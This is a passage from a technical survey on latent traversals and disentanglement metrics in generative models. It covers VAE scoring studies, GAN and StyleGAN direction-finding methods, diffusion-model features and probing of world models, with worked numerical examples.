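When images are simple, researchers can measure the factors from the decoder's output. The average position of the white pixels gives the position of a white shape, and the number of white pixels gives its size. Measuring both at every step of every traversal produces a table of how each factor changes with each latent dimension. The table does not depend on the encoder.

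Kleinman and colleagues print traversals next to the table of DCI importance weights. Their model receives pairs of images that share some factors, with separate dimensions for shared and unshared factors. In the Shapes3D experiment, the colours of the floor, wall and object differed within a pair, and both the table and the traversals showed these colours in the dimensions for unshared factors. Since the table comes from the encoder and the traversals from the decoder, their agreement is stronger evidence than either alone.

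### The study of 12,000 models

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved the impossibility theorem and also used such scores to test how reliably VAEs separate factors. They trained 12,600 models, covering six VAE variants at six strengths of regularisation on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. The datasets were small and mostly artificial, such as white shapes on a plain or noisy background, toy figures and rendered cars.

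The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily. On average, the method accounted for 37% of the variance in the scores, and the method and strength together accounted for 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A lucky run at a bad setting often beat an unlucky run at a good one. Locatello and colleagues conclude that seeds and settings matter more than the method. This is true of seeds and settings combined, but the strength added only 22 percentage points to the method's 37%.

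They also looked for a way to pick good models without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and the total training loss showed no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Reusing a setting chosen on a labelled dataset helped only a little. When they chose the best setting by one score on one dataset and applied it to a different dataset, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials. When they also judged the result by a different score, the figure was 54.9%.

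A clean traversal grid from one run is weak evidence about the method that produced it, because another seed might have given a mixed grid.

Stronger regularisation generally made the sampled codes less dependent on each other but made the posterior means more dependent. Traversals usually start from the means, so the correlations between the means are the relevant ones for checking whether dimensions are independent.

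Later work has done more to explain disentanglement than to improve how it is done in practice. Kleinman and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Locatello's group found that pairs of images with some factors in common help a model to separate the factors. In 2026, Simon and colleagues proved that unpaired images are enough under certain conditions. Like Allen, they also used experiments to trace part of the β-VAE's success to its diagonal posterior. But the random seed still matters a great deal, as the wide spread between their ten β-VAE runs showed, and *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, from 2025, still used labels to select its best runs.

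### Agreement between training runs

Duan and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs no labels, called unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR). It scores a model by how closely its dimensions match those of other models trained with the same settings but different seeds. According to *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020), this relies on the assumptions that disentangled models of the same data should be alike, apart from the order and sign of their dimensions, and that entangled models should each mix the factors differently.

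The procedure has four steps:

1. Train several models for each setting, with different seeds.
2. Pair each model with a number of others that have the same setting.
3. For each pair, encode the same images with both models and calculate how strongly every dimension of one is related to every dimension of the other, ignoring the sign.
4. Turn each of these tables into a score, and give each model the median of its scores.

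In step 4, each active dimension of either model gets a value equal to the square of its strongest correlation r, divided by the sum of its correlations with all the dimensions of the other model. The score for the pair is the average of these values over the active dimensions of both models. For example, if the correlation matrix for two two-dimensional models has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the rows give 0.81/1.0 and 0.64/1.0, the columns give 0.81/1.1 and 0.64/0.9, and the average is 0.72. A perfect match gives 1. If one run has learned the halves model and another brightness and contrast, all four correlations are 0.71 and the score is 0.35.

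(The version that Duan and colleagues preferred replaces the correlations with weights from a sparse linear regression.)

They tested the ranking on 5,400 models. On two datasets with labels, its average rank correlation with four labelled scores was 0.54, or 0.60 when they compared models across all settings. The labelled scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so the ranking agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The ranking also worked with few runs. For β-VAEs on the white shapes, its correlation with one labelled score was 0.51 using five comparisons per model and 0.61 using 45.

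In one example, two models had similar FactorVAE scores, 0.774 and 0.751, but their UDR scores were 0.444 and 0.607. Duan and colleagues judged from the traversals that the second model was clearly better disentangled. The FactorVAE score tolerates rotations, which could explain such a case.

But runs can also learn the same wrong factors. With strongly correlated lamps, for example, every linear VAE learns brightness and contrast, so the UDR score is close to 1. Conversely, a single disentangled model among entangled ones gets a low score because no other model resembles it. Circular factors can also lower the score, because the angle at which a sine and cosine pair starts is arbitrary. Two models whose starting angles differ by 45 degrees would have correlations of only 0.71 on those dimensions.

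Duan and colleagues also point out that the ranking does not penalise models for leaving out factors, and that models that leave some out often score higher. This bias matters for traversals, and the ranking should therefore be used only to compare models with about the same number of active dimensions.

### Top-ranked models that mixed rotation and lighting

In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion*, Pfau, Higgins and colleagues (2020) applied the ranking to a harder problem. They rendered 100,000 images each of two well-known 3D models, a bunny and a dragon, with random orientations and lighting directions. For each object they trained 130 β-VAEs, using ten seeds at each of 13 values of β between 1 and 30.

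No model had a UDR score near 1. The best models had two or four active dimensions. Pfau and colleagues traversed each active dimension from −2.5 to 2.5, and each one changed both the object's rotation and its lighting. The encoder also mixed the two factors. Across 100 images with the same lighting and different rotations, or the same rotation and different lighting, no active dimension stayed nearly constant.

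The top-ranked models had too few active dimensions to represent orientation and lighting completely, which fits the bias that Duan and colleagues describe. An orientation in three dimensions takes three numbers to specify and a direction of light takes two, so a complete description needs at least five.

Pfau and colleagues also tested an algorithm that looks for separate groups of directions in a set of codes. Given the true orientations and light directions, it found the two groups with an average error of 0.02 radians. On the β-VAE codes, its errors were 1.30 radians for the bunny and 1.15 for the dragon, compared with 1.26 expected by chance. Rotating the β-VAE's axes afterwards would therefore not be enough alone to fix the failure.

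A ranking always puts something first, even if every score is low, so the first thing to check is the score itself. The second is the traversal, which immediately showed the mixing in this case.

### The separation index

Lang and colleagues needed a summary for data without labels and derived one from the heatmaps of their feature-variance method, FVH-LT. Their latent space separation index (LSSI) measures how little the heatmaps overlap. Let Aₖ be the heatmap of dimension k, written as a list of pixel variances, and let ‖A‖ be the sum of the absolute values in a list. The central part of the index is

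S = Σ ‖Aₖ − Aⱼ‖ / Σ (‖Aₖ‖ + ‖Aⱼ‖),

where both sums run over all pairs of dimensions. The heatmaps of the halves model are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so S is 2/2, or 1. Those for brightness and contrast are both (0.5, 0.5), so S is 0. These values are the same whether the room has two lamps or a dimmer, and Lang and colleagues describe the index as a non-causal stand-in for disentanglement.

They multiply S by two corrections, each between 0 and 1. Both use only the largest values in the heatmaps, as many as there are pixels. The first correction, coverage, is the share of pixels that have at least one of these values. The second, evenness, is low if a few dimensions account for most of them. If πₖ is the share of dimension k, the effective number of dimensions is 1/Σπₖ², and

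evenness = (effective number − 1) / (number of active dimensions − 1),

with an upper limit of 1. Two dimensions with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an effective number of 1.22 and an evenness of 0.22.

The index was high for the two simulated tables of numbers and low for both image datasets. Lang and colleagues report the corrections separately, so it is possible to divide them out and recover S:

| Data | Index | S, all dimensions | Coverage | Evenness | S, active dimensions only |
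|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated table, 15 columns | 0.891 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Simulated table, 100 columns | 0.913 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.116 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | 0.184 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The last column matters because inactive dimensions inflate the index. An inactive dimension has a black heatmap, which overlaps with nothing, so the formula treats it as perfectly separate from every active one. Suppose a model of the two halves has ten dimensions, of which only brightness and contrast are active. Their heatmaps are identical, but the 16 pairs of an active and an inactive dimension raise S to 16/18. Both corrections are 1, so the index is 0.89, about the same as for the first simulated table. The index is 0 when calculated on the active dimensions alone. Lang and colleagues give this version in an appendix, and it is the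 better one to report. It is 0.090 for CelebA and 0.096 for MNIST.

### Low scores beside persuasive pictures

The traversals of the face model looked convincing, but its index was only 0.116, mostly because of low evenness. A few of its 14 active dimensions produced most of the variance, so the effective number of dimensions was only about 4.7. Background and lighting affect many pixels, and squaring the changes increases their share of the variance further. The model is not necessarily entangled just because some factors change more pixels than others.

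For the digits, coverage is the largest cause. Many pixels near the border are black in every image, so no dimension needs to change them. Even an ideal model of MNIST would therefore score below the maximum on coverage.

The active dimensions do overlap in both cases, but what the overlap means depends on the factors. Turning a head and changing its skin tone are separate factors, yet they affect many of the same pixels. The Gaussian blob is the extreme case, since a perfect pair of dimensions for horizontal and vertical position would have an S close to 0. The low index for the faces is therefore compatible with the names that Lang and colleagues gave the dimensions. For the digits, it agrees with the pictures, in which single dimensions passed through several digits.

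The simulated tables were much easier to separate because their factors affect largely separate columns, which raises the index. A difference between 0.9 on a table and 0.1 on photographs mostly reflects the data.

Comparisons on the same data are more useful, but the gap between models can depend on which dimensions are counted. On MNIST, the full index was 0.184 for Lang and colleagues' own model and at most 0.095 for five others. On the active dimensions alone, the lead shrank to 0.096 against 0.074.

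Lang and colleagues also report that the index rises and falls consistently with two labelled scores on the simulated tables, but their figures for the 15-column table don't entirely support this. A variant called DIP-VAE-I had a higher index than a β-VAE (0.633 against 0.366) but lower labelled scores (0.84 on both, against 0.90 and 0.89). The best model on the labelled measures did have the highest index.

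### Asking people to use the dimensions

None of these scores involves a person, so they can't show whether a dimension is interpretable. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in their study. They tested whether disentanglement helps a classifier learn from fewer examples, found that it did not do so reliably, and left the question of interpretability unanswered.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) introduced a test of interpretability in which a participant sees a target image and adjusts the latent dimensions until the model's output matches it. The test distinguished models designed to differ in interpretability better than baseline methods did. Participants' performance also agreed with several separate measures of how well they felt they understood the model.

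The study then applied the task to many disentanglement methods. It found evidence that methods known to improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models easier to understand on real data. This supports using labelled toy datasets to choose a method, but not to choose a particular trained model, because the random seed matters so much.

Matching a target is harder than watching a traversal. A viewer can recognise that a row shows a face turning without knowing how far a given step turns it, or whether that step has the same effect on another face. A participant in the reconstruction task needs to know both, and also has to combine the dimensions.

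The result of the task depends on how well the participant understands the controls as well as on the model, as the two-halves picture shows. Suppose both halves start at 0 and the target has a left half of 1 and a right half of 0.2. With the halves model, two adjustments are enough. With brightness and contrast, someone who doesn't understand the controls might keep using brightness to match the left half and contrast to match the right. The picture then goes from (1, 1) to (1.8, 0.2), (1, −0.6), (0.2, 0.2) and back to (1, 1), and never reaches the target. Someone who understands the controls sets the brightness so that the average is right, then adjusts the contrast, and also needs only two adjustments. A practice round can therefore change the result considerably.

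The study in which people labelled face dimensions measured whether they agreed on names, while Wang and Ponce's experiment measured whether viewers noticed a change. People who agree on a dimension's name may still be unable to use it to produce a particular face.

To compare two models in this way, an investigator could record the share of targets that participants match, the time they take and the remaining error. Half the participants could first watch the traversals, to test whether traversals help people use the model. If each person attempts one target, detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80% takes about 80 participants per group, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding the difference.

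## Traversals in other image generators and in world models

The procedure so far assumes a VAE with an encoder, a decoder and a short latent code. Many image generators and some world models (networks that predict how a scene will change) lack one of these. The heatmap formulas still work, because their only input is a series of pictures, but the investigator has to choose again what to vary.

| Model | What to vary | Main complication |
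|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | A direction that has to be found first | No encoder, and the raw axes are arbitrary |
| Hierarchical VAE | One entry in one of many latent grids | Later grids depend on earlier ones |
| Latent diffusion model | A direction in the network's internal activations | Each latent entry covers one patch of the picture |
| World model | A direction in the latent state | Often no decoder |

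### Finding directions in an adversarial network

A GAN's generator is like a decoder without an encoder. Traversals therefore usually start from a randomly drawn code, and there are no posteriors from which to calculate each dimension's KL term.

A bigger problem is that nothing in an ordinary GAN favours some axes over others, whereas the diagonal posterior does this in a VAE. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that the input noise z has the same distribution in every direction, so its axes are no better than random directions. In the paper's comparisons, every random direction changed a mixture of pose and appearance.

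They find better directions with principal component analysis. The method is simplest for StyleGAN, which first converts z into an intermediate code w of 512 numbers:

1. Draw many random values of z and calculate w for each.
2. Find the direction in which these codes vary most. This is the first principal component, v₁. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.
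3. Take the code w of one image and add a multiple of one component: w′ = w + xₖvₖ.
4. Generate a picture for each value of xₖ.

The spread of the sampled codes along vₖ gives a natural range for xₖ. Härkönen and colleagues found that the distribution of these coordinates has a single peak but isn't normal, so percentiles are safer limits than three standard deviations.

BigGAN has no intermediate latent code, so GANSpace applies principal component analysis to the output of the first linear layer, then uses linear regression to translate each component back into a direction in z.

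In every model examined, the first 20 components accounted for all the large changes in layout and viewpoint. One test on cat pictures fixed the first eight components and randomised the other 504. The cat and the background changed, but the pose and camera angle stayed roughly the same. When eight random directions were fixed instead, almost everything changed.

The components still do not separate attributes cleanly. On faces, the second component changed both head rotation and apparent gender, although changing w only in the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Making a car sportier also changed the background to an open road, which probably reflects marketing photographs. A direction's effect also depends on the starting code, since one that added wrinkles to adults did almost nothing to a child's face.

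#### The singular vectors of the first layer

In *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, Shen and Zhou (2020) present SeFa, which computes traversal directions from the generator's weights without sampling. The generator's first step is y = Az + b, where z is the latent code and A is a matrix of trained weights. Moving z by α along a direction n changes y by αAn, whatever the starting code. SeFa finds the directions of length 1 for which ‖An‖² is largest. These are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, which are also the leading right singular vectors of A.

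Suppose z has two dimensions and A has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). A step of 1 along either raw axis changes y by 2.24, so the axes seem equally important. AᵀA has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), with eigenvalues of 9 and 1. A step of 1 along the first eigenvector, (0.71, 0.71), therefore changes y by 3, while a step of 1 along the second, (0.71, −0.71), changes it by only 1.

*OptGAN* (2022) describes GANSpace as principal component analysis of the codes and SeFa as approximately the same analysis of the weights. For a linear layer that receives standard normal inputs, the two give the same directions. They can differ in StyleGAN because SeFa doesn't account for how much w varies along each direction.

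SeFa takes less than a second per model, but it misses features that cause little variation. On faces, its best direction for glasses was the same as its direction for gender. Moving along that direction changed a classifier's gender score by 0.55 and its glasses score by 0.09. A method trained on labelled faces changed the glasses score by 0.24.

A large effect is no guarantee of a meaningful one either. Ten annotators judged 50 SeFa directions in the last layers of a streetscape model. It appears that 36 changed the picture obviously and 15 of these were meaningful. (The caption assigns the two numbers the other way round, but then more directions would be meaningful than had an obvious effect.)

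### StyleSpace: channels that act on one region

In StyleGAN2, the individual axes of the style parameters are meaningful. Each layer computes these parameters from w, and each parameter scales one feature map, a grid of activations inside the generator. Rotating the axes would therefore mix operations that the network applies separately.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied these parameters, which they call channels. A generator of 1024 × 1024 pictures has 9,088 channels, of which 6,048 act on feature maps and 3,040 on the conversion to colour.

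The researchers used DCI scores to compare the latent spaces, with labels from classifiers of facial attributes. The disentanglement score was 0.31 for z, 0.54 for w and 0.75 for the style channels. Because the classifiers can make mistakes, they used only the 2% of images with the highest score for each attribute and the 2% with the lowest. This gives cleaner labels but makes the result less informative about ordinary faces.

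To find channels with a local effect, they proceed as follows:

1. Generate a picture and calculate how sensitive each part of it is to each channel, on a grid of 32 × 32 cells. This gradient map is a coarse version of a Jacobian column.
2. Use a segmentation model to assign every cell to a category, such as hair or mouth.
3. For each category, keep the cells with the highest gradients, as many as the category has in this picture.
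4. Calculate the overlap score, which is the number of kept cells that belong to the category, divided by the square of the category's size.
5. Repeat this for 1,000 pictures. A channel counts as locally active if the same category scores highest in most of them and the runner-up does so at most half as often.

Step 4 divides by the square of the category's size to correct for chance. If a category has m of the 1,024 cells, m randomly chosen cells overlap with it in m²/1,024 cells on average, so dividing by m² gives a chance level of 1/1,024 for a category of any size. If the mouth has 20 cells and 15 of the kept cells fall there, the score is 15/400, about 38 times the chance level. If clothes have 200 cells and 120 of the kept cells fall there, the score is 120/40,000, only about three times the chance level.

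Step 3 always selects some cells, even for a channel that does nothing, like the percentile cutoff in the driving model of Bairouk and colleagues. But here the selected cells have to favour the same category in most of 1,000 pictures, which is unlikely to happen through noise alone.

| Training pictures | Locally active channels | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | Clothes (34.9%), hair (21%) |
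| Bedrooms | 421 | Bed (27.6%) |
| Cars | 913 | Windows (33.1%), wheels (27.3%) |

For faces, this is 31% of the channels that act on feature maps. None of the 3,040 colour channors had a local effect. The researchers judged that, for each region, between four and ten of the ten most localised channels controlled a meaningful attribute. Different channels for the ear controlled its visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. Location is therefore a good way to shortlist channels, but it doesn't show which attribute each one controls.

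Wu and colleagues also look for the channels that control a particular attribute, such as grey hair, using only 10 to 30 example pictures. They express each channel's value as a number of standard deviations from its average, then divide the examples' mean deviation by their spread. If the examples lie on average 2 standard deviations above the channel's average, with a spread of 0.5, the channel scores 4. Channels for correlated attributes can also score highly, such as one for wrinkles, since grey-haired people tend to be older.

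### Changing one region and holding the rest

An investigator can also reverse the question and look for a direction that changes a chosen set of pixels. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, do this with two Jacobians, one for the features that should change and one for those that should stay fixed. For a small step δ, they maximise

‖J_change δ‖² while keeping ‖J_fixed δ‖² close to 0.

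Suppose a generator has two latent dimensions. Raising the first by 1 changes a pixel inside the chosen region by 2 and a pixel outside it by 1. Raising the second by 1 changes both pixels by 1. The unit direction (0.89, 0.45) has the largest effect on the inside pixel, 2.24, but it also changes the outside pixel by 1.34. The direction (0.71, −0.71) doesn't change the outside pixel, but it changes the inside pixel by only 0.71, about two thirds less.

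A real picture has far more pixels than the code has dimensions, so there may be no direction that leaves all the outside pixels unchanged. The method therefore excludes the directions that affect the fixed features most, up to a cutoff that the user sets (0.95 or 0.99 in the experiments). It then ranks the remaining directions by their effect on the chosen region.

These directions apply only near one code, so the more accurate version of the method recalculates them at every step and follows a curved path. Each recalculation needs a Jacobian, which requires generating 513 pictures for a code of 512 numbers. For living rooms, each step took about 15 seconds, so a path of ten steps took about two and a half minutes.

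When the region is set to the eyes or the mouth, the example pictures preserve the rest of the face better than those from StyleSpace. In living rooms, furniture that should have stayed fixed often moved slightly at each step, and artefacts became more noticeable further from the starting picture. The method also did worse on gender, which often has only a small local gradient.

The method selects directions that mainly change the chosen region, so a heatmap concentrated there is not evidence that the generator represents the region separately. The failures are more informative. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the moving furniture to entangled features in the latent space.

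### Hierarchical VAEs

A hierarchical VAE divides its latent variables into groups and generates them in order, each depending on those before it:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂ | z₁) p(z₃ | z₁, z₂) …

In Vahdat and Kautz's *NVAE* (2020), the first group of latent variables is a small grid, and later grids double in width and height. The early groups capture relations across the whole picture, while the later groups capture local detail. *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality* (2022) suggests that early groups would naturally encode colour and shape, and that late groups would encode texture.

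NVAE and a similar model, VDVAE, have far too many latent variables to traverse them all. According to *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), their latent spaces are several orders of magnitude larger than the input. The paper also cites a finding that only about 3% of VDVAE's latent space is necessary and that the rest brings only marginal gains.

Ranking groups by KL can lead an investigator to the wrong ones. Luhman and Luhman (2023) explain in *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* that most of the information in a natural image describes barely perceptible detail, so the fine grids may have the highest total KL even if their traversals show almost nothing. It is better to rank dimensions by KL within each grid, starting with the coarsest grid.

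Luhman and Luhman's solution was to remove such detail with a separate autoencoder, then train the hierarchical VAE on the result. On pictures of churches, this reduced the FID, a measure of the difference between generated and real images, from 44.36 to 7.89.

Holding the other dimensions fixed also becomes ambiguous. Suppose an early variable a sets the prior for a later variable b, which has a mean of 2a and a standard deviation of 0.1. The traversal starts at a = 0 and b = 0.05, and then a rises to 1. If b stays at 0.05, it is 19.5 standard deviations below its new mean, which would practically never happen. Alternatively, b can stay half a standard deviation above its mean, which moves it to 2.05. The first choice isolates the direct effect of a, while the second also includes its effect through b and usually gives more realistic pictures. A caption should state which one was used.

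The architecture also limits how far a variable's effect can reach. In a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, one entry of a 4 × 4 grid corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels, and one entry of a 32 × 32 grid to a block of 2 × 2. If five convolutions with 3 × 3 filters follow at full resolution, the effect of the entry in the 32 × 32 grid can spread five pixels in each direction, to 12 × 12 at most. The changed area in its heatmap would be small even with random weights, so heatmaps are comparable only between entries of the same grid, and the untrained decoder described earlier is an especially useful control.

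### The latent grid of a diffusion model

In a latent diffusion model, an autoencoder compresses pictures into a latent grid, and a diffusion network learns to generate such grids from noise. In an example from the blog post *Generative modelling in latent space*, a picture of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 × 32 positions with 8 channels, or 8,192 numbers. Each position corresponds to a patch of 8 × 8 pixels.

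Changing one of these numbers mainly alters its own patch. The heatmap is a small spot whether the patch shows a dog's eye or the sky, so it shows where the number acts but very little about what it means. The post calls such latents "advanced pixels" because they summarise texture without capturing what the picture shows. Displayed as colours, they look like a noisy, low-resolution version of the picture.

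The usual traversal range of −3 to 3 doesn't apply either. These autoencoders typically multiply the KL term by a weight several orders of magnitude below 1, which is too weak to make the codes follow a normal distribution. The investigator should therefore take the range from the data. Such a small weight also removes almost all of the pressure that helps a β-VAE separate factors.

#### Sliders and sparse features

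More meaningful controls come from inside the diffusion network. One kind is a learned slider, which is a direction or small set of weight changes fitted to a single attribute. The user can vary its strength. Since the attribute is already known, the traversal is only needed to check whether the slider changes that attribute and nothing else. *SAEdit* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to provide continuous controls of this sort.

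A sparse autoencoder can also supply thousands of features without names. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes 10,240 of them in one layer of the image generator SDXL-Turbo. This layer divides the picture into 16 × 16 patches, so each feature has a map of where it is active. In Goodfire's app, users can paint groups of features onto the patches, drag them elsewhere or erase them.

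Such a map shows where a feature is active but, unlike a change heatmap, doesn't show the effect of altering it.

Goodfire found that a feature for hands on the face in distress adapted to the subject. On a monkey, it moved the paws to the face instead of adding human hands. Other features encoded only a position, such as the corners of the picture, and their automatic labels were often misleading. A single feature was not always enough to produce an object. For example, a blend of many features produced a cat's head, but the strongest feature in the blend produced a different creature when used alone.

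#### An experiment with 1,000 edits

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well single features work as controls. They trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two generators, covering five layers, three types of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the input. Their benchmark has 100 target concepts, such as a red dress, in ten contexts each.

To find a feature for a concept, they collect the 64 image patches that activate each feature most and summarise them with SigLIP 2, a model that places pictures and text in a common space. They then choose the feature whose summary best matches the concept's description. A variant first subtracts the description "dress" from "red dress", so that the match depends more on the colour.

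A segmentation model marks the dress, and the intervention changes the activations only there:

h′ = h + ρRû.

Here h is the activation at one position, û is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, R is the typical size of activations at that step, and ρ is the strength. The prompt, the starting noise and all other settings stay the same, as in a good traversal. Xu and colleagues then separately measure how much better the marked region matches the description and how much the rest of the picture changes.

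In the best case, a single feature produced 86% as much improvement as a reference method that has access to the target picture's activations. Subtracting the generic description increased the average improvement in every setting tested but did not consistently reduce changes elsewhere.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because each edit is reported at its best strength, chosen after trying several. The same model, SigLIP 2, also selects the feature and scores the result, so a feature could score well by matching peculiarities of that model. A second model or human judges would give a more independent score.

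One example shows why it helps to measure the two effects separately. Raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 did not improve the dress any further but nearly doubled the perceptual change outside it. The mask limits where the intervention takes place, but later layers can carry its effects to the rest of the picture.

### A robot policy's latent code

Some robot policies choose actions from a compressed code of the camera image. In Batra and Sukhatme's robot-arm model, discussed earlier, the code has 20 dimensions, and each takes one of about 20 learned values. A finely spaced traversal from −1 to 1 therefore passes through many values that the decoder hardly ever received in training. Stepping through only the learned values would show whether the cube still jumps suddenly from table to gripper between neighbouring values.

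Batra and Sukhatme tested the policy on a real arm, with 20 attempts per condition. It succeeded 16 times under normal conditions, as did each of two policies without the disentangled code. It succeeded 17 times with the overhead lights on, while the others succeeded 0 and 3 times. It succeeded 6 times when a grey cube replaced the red one, and the others never did.

This is strong evidence that the policy as a whole works better under new lighting, but not that the dimensions in the traversal are the reason. The policy also pulls unfamiliar latent values towards familiar ones, which could help by itself. A more direct test, like the one on the driving model's steering, would be to change the dimension for the cube's sideways position and record whether the arm's reach shifts in the same direction.

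### World models without a decoder

Some world models predict the next latent code and never produce a picture. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives I-JEPA as an example and provides software in which a decoder is optional. To see the effect of an edit in such a model, an investigator can train a probe, a small network that reads a known quantity from the code.

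In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli used both probes and decoded pictures to study LeWorldModel, which had learned from a simulation of a round arm pushing a T-shaped block. The probes for the arm's position, the block's position and the block's angle all had an R² (the share of variance that a prediction explains) of at least 0.984 on new data. A small added decoder showed whether the edited codes still gave coherent pictures.

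The most successful edits moved the code along the weights of a linear formula fitted to a quantity. Such a step always changes the formula's result, even if the model doesn't use that direction. For example, if the weights are (3, 4), a step of length 1 along them raises the result by 5. Separate probes and a picture are therefore needed as a check, although they also depend on the code they receive.

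On ten test frames, these edits moved the arm's position by 60 to 340 pixels and left the scene coherent. None of the methods moved the block without moving the arm nearly as far, even though the probes recovered both positions accurately, which shows that the code does distinguish them. orikabeli attributes this to the training data, in which the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the model has no need to separate the two. This explanation is plausible but untested. Training on frames with independently placed arms and blocks, as orikabeli suggests, would test it.

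A linear probe could read the block's horizontal position from the first layer, with an R² of 0.73, but edits had little selective effect before the tenth layer.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) instead measured how shifting a model's internal activations changed its predictions. The model, IRIS, had learned to simulate the video game Breakout. Larger shifts along a probe's direction changed the predicted next frame more, with a correlation of 0.97 between shift size and frame change. Shifts along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of shifts along the ball's.

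Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these representations. But a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the prediction more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. It also measures how much the prediction changes but not whether the predicted ball moves the right way.

#### Effects on later predictions

An edit to a world model should also have the right consequences over time. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests this on simulated collisions between two objects. The model takes numbers instead of pictures as input and has a 192-dimensional latent state.

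The researchers compared latent states from pairs of simulations that differed only in one object's velocity, and found the main directions in which the states differed. A single edit along four of these directions was enough to set a new velocity. The model then predicted the next 12 steps without further correction, and the results met the criteria they had set in advance. The effect soon spread beyond the four directions to the rest of the state. Edits to an object's position failed the checks for specificity, so success with one property doesn't guarantee success with another.

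A probe can also read a state accurately from a model that predicts the effects of actions badly. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) changed a simulated cheetah's actions, rather than the latent code, and compared the predicted and real effects on its speed five steps later. A probe could read the current speed from three versions of LeWorldModel with an R² of about 0.6. Their predictions of the actions' effects had an R² between −6.33 and −3.36, much worse than predicting no effect at all. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, did better, but their predictions explained at most about 6% of the variance in the effects.
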